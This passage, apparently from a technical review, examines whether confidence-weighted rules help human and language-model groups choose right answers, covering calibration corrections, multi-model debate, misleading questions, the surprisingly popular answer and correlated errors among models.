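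The researchers also tested whether people felt more confident or just said so. On some trials, participants could ask for an easier second look before answering, and the researchers took a refusal as a sign of private confidence. In the joint-decision task, participants who reported more confidence alongside an overconfident partner were no more likely to refuse, which suggests that their private confidence had not changed. Without feedback, private confidence may have shifted too, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.09 and p = 0.10). Friedemann and colleagues connect matching in joint decisions with a wider tendency to give partners equal influence, whatever their ability.

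Matching did not make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was about 0.66 with either kind of partner. The ratings moved up or down together, so a correction fitted to that particular pair could undo the shift, but it could be wrong for the same person with a different partner.

### Models from different developers

Language models also differ in how much confidence they report, but engineers can correct the scores before a group uses them. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), an early system, had different models discuss a question in rounds and then take a vote weighted by confidence. The models tended to report high confidence for everything, so the system used a fixed formula to spread the scores out before weighting the votes. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the weighted vote beat both a majority vote and choosing the most confident model's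 answer.

Spreading out the confidence scores can improve a weighted vote, but it doesn't make them comparable across models. The system applied the same formula to every model, so two models that both reported 90% still got equal weight, regardless of how often each was right.

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, corrected each model's confidence separately. They paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4, all from 2024. Both models answered a question, saw each other's reasons and confidence, and debated for two more rounds. The system then adopted the more confident model's answer. Confidence was either a number the model stated or the geometric mean of its answer's token probabilities.

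Their most reliable correction was Platt scaling, which turns a raw score x into a probability:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Ax + B)))

The values of A and B come from past answers whose correctness is known. Because each model gets its own values, the same raw score can become 85% for one model and 60% for another.

Lin and Hooi then measured how often the right model was the more confident one when GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 gave different answers with different confidence. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the right model had the higher raw token probability before the debate in 60.8% of these cases. The figure was 66.8% with Platt scaling and 68.3% with temperature scaling, which adjusts how sharply a model's probability is concentrated on its preferred tokens. These percentages cover different sets of questions, with 212 cases for raw scores and 394 for Platt scaling, probably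 because raw scores often tied.

After one round of debate, the difference was much larger. Among the remaining disagreements, the model with the right answer had the higher raw score in only 27 of 99 cases. With Platt scaling, it had the higher score in 100 of 174. Final accuracy was 80.1% with raw scores and 83.5% with Platt scaling. It was 80.5% when the models saw no confidence scores, so raw scores brought no benefit here.

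Platt scaling fits a model's confidence to all of its answers, not specifically to the disputed ones. Even after this scaling, following the more confident model was wrong in about a third of the first-round disagreements.

Correcting confidence scores did not always improve accuracy. Lin and Hooi's results allow 16 comparisons between Platt scaling and raw confidence, across two pairs of models, four sets of questions and two kinds of confidence. Platt scaling was better in 12, worse in three and equal in one, with an average gain of 1.4 points. Another correction, histogram binning, replaces each score with the share of past answers in the same range that were right. Applied to stated confidence, it lowered accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, even though it was fitted to each model separately.

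Debate between models of unequal accuracy beat the stronger model on MATH but not on BIGGSM. On BIGGSM, a set of long arithmetic problems, Phi-4 alone was right 76.0% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 62.8%. No version of the debate matched Phi-4, although the one that used Platt scaling on token probabilities came close at 74.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the gap between the models was almost as large (73.0% and 60.0%), but the same version of the debate reached 78.5%. The models exchanged reasons as well as confidence, so the weaker model could still contribute useful reasoning.

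### Correcting confidence during use

*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) updates each model's correction as results come in, because a fixed correction can fail when the questions change. It divides the confidence scale into three bands and, for each model in each band, keeps running averages of the model's accuracy and stated confidence. It then multiplies new confidence figures by the ratio of average accuracy to average stated confidence. If a model has been right 60% of the time while stating 90% confidence, the ratio is about 0.67, and its next 90% becomes 60%.

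Each new result has a weight of 4%, so the averages mostly reflect the last 25 or so answers in a band. When a band has few answers, the method relies on the model's overall ratio. Armstrong proves that reacting faster to failures than to successes biases the estimate. For a model that is right 80% of the time, doubling the weight of failures would lower its estimated accuracy to 67%.

Armstrong tested the method on 18 models that wrote programs independently. When exactly one model in a pair solved a task, he checked whether that model was more confident, counting ties as half. He also had the whole group choose a program by adding up the confidence behind each one.

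| Set of coding tasks | More confident model right, before correction | After correction | Group's choice right, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 46.5% | 81.7% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| MBPP | 49.9% | 81.3% | 87.9% | 92.3% |
| BigCodeBench (hard tasks) | 42.4% | 63.4% | 13.9% | 27.9% |

Before correction, following the more confident model was no better than chance on the first two sets and worse than chance on BigCodeBench, where models with higher average confidence tended to solve fewer tasks (r = −0.69). The result depends partly on which models are in the group. Among the nine cloud models, the more confident model was right in 45.7% of pairs, which is statistically compatible with 50%.

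The improvement in the group's choices was clear on MBPP and BigCodeBench but inconclusive on HumanEval. Ties affected the leading answer on 60% to 79% of tasks, so the uncorrected figures also depend on how the system breaks them. With ties broken at random, the correction improved the group's accuracy by 8.8 points on HumanEval, 10.6 on MBPP and 12.8 on BigCodeBench. Armstrong did not test whether the corrected group was better than its best single model, a test that unequal human pairs failed.

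Much of the correction seems to come from learning how good each model is. After the questions changed, a version with one band, and so one multiplier per model, was on most tests about as well calibrated as the version with three bands. A simpler method ignored stated confidence and used each model's success rate over its last 200 answers. When both methods started on BigCodeBench without any history, the simpler one had an ECE of about 0.04, compared with 0.13 for Armstrong's.

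The order reversed when the tasks changed from HumanEval to the harder BigCodeBench. The 200-answer success rate then had an ECE of about 0.44, plausibly because it still reflected many easy tasks. Armstrong's method had an ECE of 0.13, and the best of the five alternatives had 0.15. A track record can make models comparable only while it reflects the kind of question currently being asked.

The method also needs feedback on whether every model's answer was right, including the answers the group rejected. When it received feedback only on the model with the highest corrected confidence, its ECE on BigCodeBench rose by 0.30 or more. Programmers can get the missing results by running every program through the same tests, but a hospital that stops a drug order may never learn whether the reviewer who approved it was right.

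## Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Even when equal confidence means equal accuracy, the most-confident rule helps a group only if its members' confidence varies with whether they are right. Suppose two drug reviewers, whose errors are independent, report 70% confidence in every judgment and are right 70% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but whenever they disagree, their confidence is tied and the group has to toss a coin. The pair is right 70% of the time, the same as either reviewer alone.

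Suppose that each reviewer reports 90% on a random half of the orders and 50% on the other half, and is calibrated at both levels. Each is still right 70% of the time overall. On three orders out of four, at least one of them reports 90%, so the pair is right 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of the time. More generally, if each reviewer reports 70% + d on half the orders and 70% − d on the rest, the pair's accuracy is 70% + d/2. The ECE is zero for every d, but AUROC rises from 0.5 for the constant reviewers to 0.74 for those who report 90% and 50%.

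A good AUROC for each member doesn't ensure that confidence will help the group choose the right answer. If both reviewers report 90% on the same orders and 50% on the rest, each still has an AUROC of 0.74, but their confidence is tied on every order and the pair's accuracy returns to 70%. AUROC compares one member's answers to different questions, whereas a group has to choose between different members' answers to the same question. If both reviewers can only tell hard orders from easy ones, their confidence does little to settle a disagreement.

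### Confidence utility

*Can Simple Transmission Chains Foster Collective Intelligence in Binary-Choice Tasks?* (Moussaïd and Yahosseini, 2016) defines confidence utility as the probability that, on a single question, a person with the right answer is more confident than a person with the wrong one.

For a pair, the effect follows directly from the definition. If a share q of people answer a two-option question correctly, the confidence utility is u, and ties never occur, then a randomly chosen pair that uses the most-confident rule is right with probability

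q² + 2q(1 − q)u

The first term covers pairs in which both people are right, and the second covers disagreements in which the more confident person is right. If 60% of people know the answer, the pair is right 84% of the time when u is 1, 60% when u is 0.5, and 36% when u is 0.

Moussaïd and Yahosseini simulated groups of ten that weighted each vote by raw confidence instead of its log-odds. In their main example, 60% of people are right, and confidence averages 0.8 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong ones, giving a confidence utility of about 0.9. The weighted vote was right 90% of the time, compared with 73% for a majority vote. When they varied the utility, the weighted vote could succeed with slightly fewer than half of people right if the utility was near 1, and could fail even with most people right if it was near 0.

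They then measured confidence utility in two sets of real judgments. In one, 109 people judged which city was larger in 1,000 pairs. In the other, 40 doctors judged whether each of 108 skin lesions was cancerous. In both sets, the utility ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 depending on the question. It tended to be high when most people were right and low when most were wrong, so confidence added little information beyond the votes themselves. On the city questions, the weighted vote was right 75% of the time and the majority vote 74%. On the lesions, both were right 65% of the time.

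How well confidence tracks accuracy varies so much between questions that a group can't safely pick its confident members on one question and follow them on the next. Shirasuna, Honda and colleagues (2023), in *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*, tested this with about 300 people, half of whom compared city populations while the other half matched cities to countries. Confidence was reliably related to accuracy on the same question for 43% of the population questions and 64% of the country questions. When the researchers used confidence on one question to predict accuracy on another, these figures fell to 13% and 20%. Choosing members by their average confidence over five or ten questions worked better than using a single question.

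### Confidence after debate

Language models often report nearly the same confidence for every answer. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models and found that stated confidence often bunched so close to the top of the scale that it couldn't be used to tell answers apart. Its average correlation with the probability the model gave its chosen answer was only 0.135.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured how debate affects this already weak signal. They formed teams of ten copies of one model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B) and tested them on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers, and on difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Each copy gave an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100, then revised it twice after receiving the other nine copies' answers, confidence and shortened reasons. In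 one comparison condition, called self-correction, each copy revised its answer without receiving any other copy's. In another, the copies received reasons from teams working on unrelated problems.

After debate, the Ministral copies reported an average confidence of 98.1 on GSM-Hard, but only 14.4% of their answers were right. The figures imply that confidence averaged about 99.7 for right answers and about 97.8 for wrong ones. An engineer could correct the overconfidence by treating a reported 98 as a 14% chance of being right, but that would not help the team find the right answers. After self-correction, average confidence was almost the same, at 97.9, although 37.3% of the answers were right.

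The last three columns of the table give the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones, in points.

| Task and model | Share right after debate | Gap after debate | Gap after self-correction | Gap after unrelated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 56.1% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 14.4% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 36.9% | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
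| Hard MMLU, Qwen | 59.9% | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral | 59.0% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Hard MMLU, Llama | 43.8% | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

In all six cases, the gap was smaller after debate than after self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to conformity, which they think raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike. But the gap narrowed about as much when the copies read reasons unrelated to the problem, so reading any text from other copies may be enough to narrow it.

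Even a small gap in average confidence could be informative if confidence rarely varied for any other reason, so the gap can't substitute for an AUROC. But ties would have left the most-confident rule with little basis for choosing an answer here. Before any discussion, 78.5% to 95.6% of confidence figures were exactly 100, depending on the model. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, all ten copies reported the same figure.

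A vote after debate was also right less often than a vote after self-correction in all six cases, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance.

### Training a model to rank its own attempts

Training can make a model's confidence more useful to a group without making the model more accurate. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. They rewarded one version only for correct final answers, and another also for its confidence margin, the difference in confidence between promising and unpromising stages of its reasoning.

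To calculate the margin, the researchers interrupted the model at several points in its reasoning and made it answer immediately, four times at each point. A point counted as promising if at least half of these answers were right. A probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activations, estimated the model's confidence at each point. The added reward was the probe's average confidence at promising points minus that at unpromising ones. This rewards the model for being more confident at promising points, but doesn't require its confidence to match any particular probability.

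The two versions were almost equally accurate on a single attempt, but they benefited differently from a vote over several attempts.

| Training reward | One attempt | Majority vote | Vote weighted by confidence | Gain from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers and confidence margin | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% | 1.5 points |
| Correct answers only | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% | 0.4 points |

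The gains came mainly from the harder competition problems, where attempts disagreed more often. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can be well calibrated across many questions and still, on a given question, be no more confident in its right attempts than in its wrong ones. The two reviewers who were always sure about the same orders and unsure about the same orders had this problem too. A third version, which Wang and colleagues rewarded for stating its confidence accurately, lost 0.8 points from confidence weighting because its confidence clustered on a few values.

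The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better ranking. The version trained on the margin was also better calibrated on the five mathematics benchmarks, with an average ECE of 0.091, compared with 0.130 for the other version. Its probe was trained alongside the model throughout, while the other version's probe was trained afterwards on attempts at only 80 problems. Some of the extra gain of only about one point may therefore come from a better probe.

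### Blocking harmful revisions

In a peer debate, confidence could also help decide whether a model should change its answer. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, models that had the right answer gave it up 7% to 70% of the time after seeing their peers' answers, depending on the model and the task. A filter could block these harmful revisions and let the others through. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, argues that building such a filter is the same problem as determining whether the model's first answer was right.

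The argument covers only cases in which a model changed its answer. If the first answer was right, the change was harmful. If it was wrong, the change either corrected it or replaced it with another wrong answer, and neither does any harm (Hu counts both as beneficial). A revision is therefore harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so any score has the same AUROC for detecting harmful revisions as for detecting right first answers. A filter that uses only the model's own signals, such as its stated confidence or internal activations, can't identify harmful revisions any better than those signals identify right first answers.

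In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked why an ice cube melts in a person's hand, and it correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice. After receiving the answers of three peers, who had all chosen the reverse, it switched to theirs. A filter could have blocked that change only by answering the original question correctly itself.

The argument is true by definition, so its usefulness in practice depends on how well a model's confidence predicts whether its answer is right. Hu had models answer multiple-choice questions, told them how many peers had chosen a different answer, and asked again. The best available signal separated right first answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.64, for Mistral-7B on questions about common misconceptions, and 0.89, for Qwen2.5-7B on school science questions. On the revised answers alone, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.86.

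Suppose a filter's scores for harmful and beneficial revisions follow two bell curves of equal width, as Hu assumes in a simulation, and the threshold is halfway between their peaks. With an AUROC of 0.64, the filter would block 60% of harmful revisions and 40% of beneficial ones. With an AUROC of 0.89, it would block 81% of harmful revisions and 19% of beneficial ones.

If a group made 100 harmful revisions and 100 that corrected a mistake, the better filter would let through 19 of the harmful ones and 81 of the corrections, for a net gain of 62 right answers. Accepting all or none of the revisions would gain nothing. The "no brake" of the title is therefore too strong for a model whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones this well. But harmful revisions can be far more common than beneficial ones. In one of Hu's data sets, 333 of 452 revisions were harmful. The weaker filter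 would let through about 133 of those and only 71 of the other 119, so the group would do better to reject every revision.

Hu tried several ways to build a better filter, and none clearly beat the model's own self-knowledge.

| Filter | Result |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold set to catch 95% of harmful revisions | Caught 95% but also blocked most beneficial ones, and did no better than plain confidence |
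| Probe of the model's internal activations | AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, within the range of the model's self-knowledge |
| Stated confidence combined with two measures based on token probabilities | Average AUROC of 0.72, against 0.78 for the best single measure |
| Classifier that reads the model's reasons for changing its answer | AUROC of 0.46, about chance |
| Agreement among repeated samples | AUROC of 0.71 at best, with no improvement from taking up to 24 samples |

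Hu also tried steering, which means directly changing a model's internal activations while it runs. The changes followed a direction associated with correct answers. Moderate steering barely changed the difference between the rates of harmful and beneficial revisions. Stronger steering of one model reduced harmful revisions more than beneficial ones, but still prevented many beneficial ones.

All of these were open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Within the Qwen2.5 family, AUROC was not clearly higher for larger models. The 72-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.81 on the science questions and 0.67 on the misconception questions, compared with 0.89 and 0.68 for the 7-billion-parameter model. On competition mathematics with free-form answers, AUROC was below 0.64, at 0.58 for one model and 0.62 for another.

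Unlike participants in real debates, the peers in the experiment also gave no reasons, so the models could not judge the other answer on its merits. A sound argument or a calculation that the model can check adds information that its original confidence did not reflect, and the limit on filters does not apply to such information. Hu also finds that groups that start out mostly wrong tend to stay wrong, and recommends adding outside evidence before a revision rather than filtering revisions afterwards.

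### Self-knowledge in frontier models

Commercial models' stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but how much better depends on the model and the task. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models up to 1,500 MMLU questions each in March and April 2026. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, without being prompted to reason first. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, at 0.81. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.77 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.65, while the smallest open model, Gemma 3 1B, was at chance.

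These figures overlap with those for Hu's much smaller models, although the two studies used different questions and Hu could choose the best of several signals. They are less precise for the strongest models, because a model that gets 95% of 1,500 questions right makes only about 75 errors to estimate an AUROC from.

An overall figure can also hide large differences between subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied and professional subjects and 0.49 on natural science. A group that followed the model's confidence on science questions would have done no better than picking at random. Cacioli found that most subject-by-subject profiles of single models were unreliable, but the average across models showed a clear pattern, with confidence most informative on applied subjects and least informative on formal reasoning and natural science.

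A newer version of a model can have a higher AUROC because it is less confident when it is wrong or because it corrects the older version's confident errors, and these changes have different consequences for a group. Claude Opus rose from 0.71 in version 4.1 to 0.80 in version 4.5. Cacioli looked at 80 questions that version 4.1 had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Version 4.5 answered 35% of them correctly and was about eight points less confident on the rest. Google's open Gemma models improved from 0.57 to 0.77 mainly because the newer one corrected 83% of the older one's confident errors. On the 32 questions that it newly got wrong, its confidence averaged 91%. A group would overrule the newer Gemma less often because it is wrong less often, but its remaining errors would be just as hard to spot.

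Smaller studies of other tasks give a similarly wide range. In the 135-trial test in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92 and the smaller GPT-5-nano had 0.64. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC could not be calculated. When small commercial models graded student work in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), Claude Haiku had an AUROC of 0.86, while Gemini Lite, which used only three different confidence values, had 0.68.

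How a model is asked about its confidence also matters. For 20 of the models, Cacioli had results from another test, in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. A model's AUROC on that test did not predict its AUROC for stated confidence on MMLU (the rank correlation was 0.00). The questions also differed, so the format may not be the only cause. A group should therefore measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on the kind of question, and with the kind of confidence, that the group will use.

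The most-confident rule could go badly wrong in a mixed group. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models judged the ages of the people who wrote three texts. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. These averages don't show how well either model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, but a group that trusted their confidence would tend to favor the weaker model.

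Weighting models by their measured reliability avoids this mistake, but it doesn't guarantee a group will beat its best member. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), three frontier models assigned a probability to every option on each question. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, even the most accurate weighting method was slightly less accurate than the best model alone.

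## Questions on which most members are wrong

People can tend to be more confident in right answers than wrong ones over a whole test, yet more confident in the wrong answers on some of its questions. Moussaïd and Yahosseini found this with city sizes and skin lesions. It is most likely to happen on misleading questions, which are those that most members get wrong when answering alone.

When most members are wrong about a question, a majority vote will usually fail. Following the most confident member could work, but only if the few who know the answer are also the most confident. The psychologist Asher Koriat has a theory of why they usually aren't.

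### Why confidence follows the popular answer

Koriat's self-consistency model describes how a person chooses between two answers and becomes more or less sure of the choice.

1. The question brings to mind a few clues, which are a small sample from a larger pool of clues associated with it.
2. The person picks the answer that most of the sampled clues support.
3. The person's confidence depends on how consistently those clues support the choice.
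4. People with similar experience draw on the same pool, although each of them samples different clues from it.

If most clues in the pool favor one answer, most people will choose it, and many of them will have drawn a one-sided sample. People who choose the other answer will more often have drawn a nearly even sample, so they are less sure. People are therefore more confident in the majority's answer, whether or not it is right.

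Koriat's example is the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, although many people think it is Sydney. Suppose 60% of the clues in the pool favor Sydney, the larger and more famous city, and each person recalls five clues. Then 68% of people choose Sydney and 32% choose Canberra. On average, 72% of the clues recalled by those who choose Sydney support their answer, compared with 66% for those who choose Canberra. A pair that follows its more confident member, tossing a coin for ties, is right 27% of the time, compared with 32% for one person alone.

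Koriat contrasts this with the question of whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, where the more confident person is more likely to be right. If 60% of the clues favored Oslo, the same process would raise accuracy from 68% for one person to 73% for a pair. In this model, confidence indicates accuracy only because what people commonly know is mostly true.

Experiments on general knowledge, memory and visual judgment fit the prediction that people are more confident in answers that more people choose. They are weaker evidence for the sampling process, because nobody observes the clues being sampled. A feeling of familiarity, for example, could produce the same pattern.

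A language model with a firm misconception will repeatedly give the same wrong answer, so confidence estimates based on repeated sampling will also be high.

### Pairs on misleading questions

In the third study of his 2012 paper, Koriat reanalyzed two experiments in which people had judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area. The experiments deliberately included many items that most people would get wrong. As in his first two studies, he paired people only for the analysis, this time forming 39 pairs, and put their confidence on a common scale.

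| Whose answer the pair adopts | Right on ordinary items | Right on misleading items |
|---|---|---|
| More confident member | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| Better member | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Less confident member | 79.3% | 31.9% |

On the misleading items, the most-confident rule was right less often than even the weaker member, who was right 25.2% of the time. If partners' errors on these items were independent, the figures imply that the more confident partner was right in only about a third of disagreements. A fourth study, using general-knowledge questions, showed the same pattern.

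Koriat also applied the rule to individuals, taking the more confident of each person's two answers to the same item, given a week apart. This raised accuracy slightly on ordinary items, from 81.2% to 82.5%, but made no reliable difference on misleading items (25.0% and 24.1%). The effect was probably smaller because a person's two answers were far less independent than two people's.

These pairs never met, so they could not correct each other's mistakes. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), Koriat studied real pairs who discussed their answers. Each of his two experiments had 40 pairs of students, who answered alone, rated their confidence, and then discussed each item until they agreed. The first experiment used eight ordinary and eight misleading pairs of lines. The second used true-or-false statements about geography, such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida", which is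 false. Koriat analyzed 14 ordinary and seven misleading statements.

| | Lines | Geography |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items: right alone | 81.9% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary items: right after discussion | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| Misleading items: right alone | 33.4% | 34.1% |
| Misleading items: right after discussion | 28.1% | 21.1% |
| Confidence before discussion, where the pair ended up wrong on a misleading item | 72.3% | 79.8% |
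| Confidence after discussion, same cases | 80.0% | 83.9% |
| Disagreements in which the more confident member prevailed | 58.1% | 65.4% |

(The figures for lines after discussion follow from averages that Koriat reports.)

Discussion made pairs less accurate on misleading items and more confident in their mistakes. Some of this effect lasted when the students answered the geography statements alone again. They were right on 25.7% of the misleading ones, down from 34.1% at the start.

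Deference to the more confident member explains only part of the drop in accuracy. That member prevailed in well under 100% of disagreements, and applying the most-confident rule to the private answers from both experiments would have lowered accuracy on misleading items by three points, to 30.8%, while discussion lowered it by about nine. Koriat suggests that the arguments partners exchanged caused the rest of the drop. If most of the clues favor the wrong answer, partners who pool their clues will usually hear more reasons for that answer. Even among pairs that started out in agreement, about one in ten switched to the opposite answer in the geography experiment.

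The geography experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the change could come from seeing the statements again, although Koriat's earlier work found little systematic change from repetition. Koriat also chose tasks in which nobody could prove the answer to a partner. Because he picked so many misleading items, the results are weak evidence of how often such questions come up. Across all items, discussion did not reliably help or hurt in either experiment.

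### Calibration that holds only on average

Suppose 80 of 100 two-option questions are ordinary and 20 are misleading. Each member is right on 85% of the ordinary questions and 35% of the misleading ones, and always reports 75% confidence. Since 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 35% = 75%, every member is calibrated over the full set.

Suppose three members give the same answer. Log-odds weighting multiplies their odds to get 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, which gives the group 96% confidence. On a misleading question, all three are right with probability 0.35³ = 4.3% and all three are wrong with probability 0.65³ = 27.5%. Three members who agree on such a question are therefore wrong 86% of the time.

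Over all 100 questions, unanimous trios are right 90% of the time instead of the expected 96%. They make about three times as many errors as expected, and 95% of those errors fall on misleading questions.

| | Three members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|
| Group confidence when unanimous | 96.4% | 99.995% |
| Right when unanimous, all questions | 89.7% | 97.8% |
| Right when unanimous, misleading questions | 13.5% | 0.4% |
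| Majority vote right, all questions | 80.8% | 83.0% |

A larger group makes the problem harder to see. When nine members agree, they are wrong about once in 46 cases, while the formula predicts about once in 20,000. The majority's accuracy also stops improving as the group grows, and it eventually falls back to 80%, because the majority of a very large group is right on every ordinary question and wrong on every misleading one.

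The members' errors are independent within each type of question but correlated over the whole set. Each member is wrong 25% of the time, but when one is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises to 41%, because the question is probably misleading. The error correlation is 0.21, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that equally accurate members are always wrong together. So even models from different families can share errors. For example, three drug reviewers that learned the same outdated dosing limit would make the same mistake on every order near that limit.

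If members could recognize a misleading question with two options, they could give the other answer and be right 65% of the time. But Koriat reports from research still under way in 2015 that people could not tell misleading questions from ordinary ones, even after being warned that some of the questions mislead most people.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method that can find the right answer even when most people are wrong without being overconfident. Each person says which answer they think is right and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The group then adopts the surprisingly popular answer, the one that receives more votes than people predicted on average.

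The question of Australia's capital shows why this can work. Suppose people know that 35% of them would choose Canberra if it were the capital, but only 5% would if Sydney were, and that everyone starts by giving Canberra a 30% chance. By Bayes' rule, people whose own evidence points to Canberra become 75% confident in it, and people whose evidence points to Sydney become 77% confident in Sydney. Majority vote, the most-confident rule and log-odds weighting all wrongly choose Sydney.

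People's predictions of the vote identify the right answer even though their confidence figures do not. A person who is 75% sure of Canberra expects 0.75 × 35% + 0.25 × 5% = 27.5% of people to choose it. A person who is 77% sure of Sydney expects about 12%. The average prediction is about 17%, but 35% choose Canberra, so it is the surprisingly popular answer. This does not depend on the exact numbers. Each person is unsure which case is real, so everyone's prediction must lie between 5% and 35%, and the right answer always gets at least as many votes as people predict.

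Prelec and colleagues tested the method on US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and the prices of artworks. Across these tests, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. These are relative reductions, so if majority vote made 20 errors, the method would still make about 16.

The method assumes that people share a rough understanding of how common each opinion would be if each answer were true. That is plausible for capitals, because someone who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital often also knows that others say Sydney, but less plausible for Koriat's lines, where a person who judges correctly has no reason to expect disagreement. If everyone predicts that 70% of people will agree with them, the surprisingly popular answer is always the majority's answer, so the method does no better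 than a majority vote.

Small groups add another difficulty. With the numbers above, a single vote for Canberra in a group of three makes it surprisingly popular, so the group would be right 73% of the time, compared with 28% for a majority vote. But if Sydney were the capital, the same rule would wrongly choose Canberra 14% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a majority vote. The method also can't help when nobody has evidence for the right answer.

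For a group of language models, someone would have to show that a model can predict other models' answers well enough. Turkmen and colleagues point to a related 2025 approach by Ai and colleagues, which weights models' votes using statistics on how the models' answers correlate.

### Shared errors among language models

The harm that shared errors do to a vote depends on whether the models fail on the same questions and whether they give the same wrong answer. If two of five models are right, the right answer wins when the other three give three different wrong answers, but loses when all three give the same one.

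*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the study controlled for company and other shared features. Better models may therefore leave a group with fewer misleading questions, but with more agreement on the wrong answers that remain.

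More recent models show the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 43 of them the majority vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer.

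Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's failure to shared errors, but unequal accuracy must have contributed too, because the weakest model was right only 57.7% of the time and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. Their conclusion that no rule could recover the right answers without supervision is too strong, since Rozza and colleagues beat their best model by weighting votes without an answer key. Some of the shared errors also came from problems with the questions. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received or a court ruling newer than their training data, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

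Correlation measures whether models fail on the same questions, even if their wrong answers differ. Turkmen and colleagues estimated correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different makers on medical questions, and 0.6 to 0.7 on MMLU. Among OpenAI's own models, the correlations were 0.7 to 0.8 on medical questions and about 0.8 on MMLU. These estimates describe an underlying tendency to fail, which the researchers represent as a bell curve for each model, so they are higher than correlations computed directly from right and wrong answers.

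From this model they derive a limit on what any number of models can achieve. If every model has accuracy α and every pair has correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited group is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.55, the average on the medical questions, the limit is 12.8%. The group errs less than a single model, which is wrong 20% of the time, but adding more models can't reduce its error rate any further. In this model, the 12.8% is exactly the share of questions on which most of the models would be wrong.

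The same ceiling appears when models estimate quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models on estimation problems. Averaging n estimates whose errors have correlation ρ is as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty estimates are equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones.

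When every model is wrong, no vote or confidence rule can choose the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 makers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so it underestimated how often the whole group failed together.

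Whether any model answered correctly depended on the question format. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. But when Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, every model failed on ten of them. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will often pick the right letter by luck, which does little to help the group recognize the right answer. Checking whether any member had the right answer therefore tends to overestimate how often the group could have found it.

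### Mixing models from different makers

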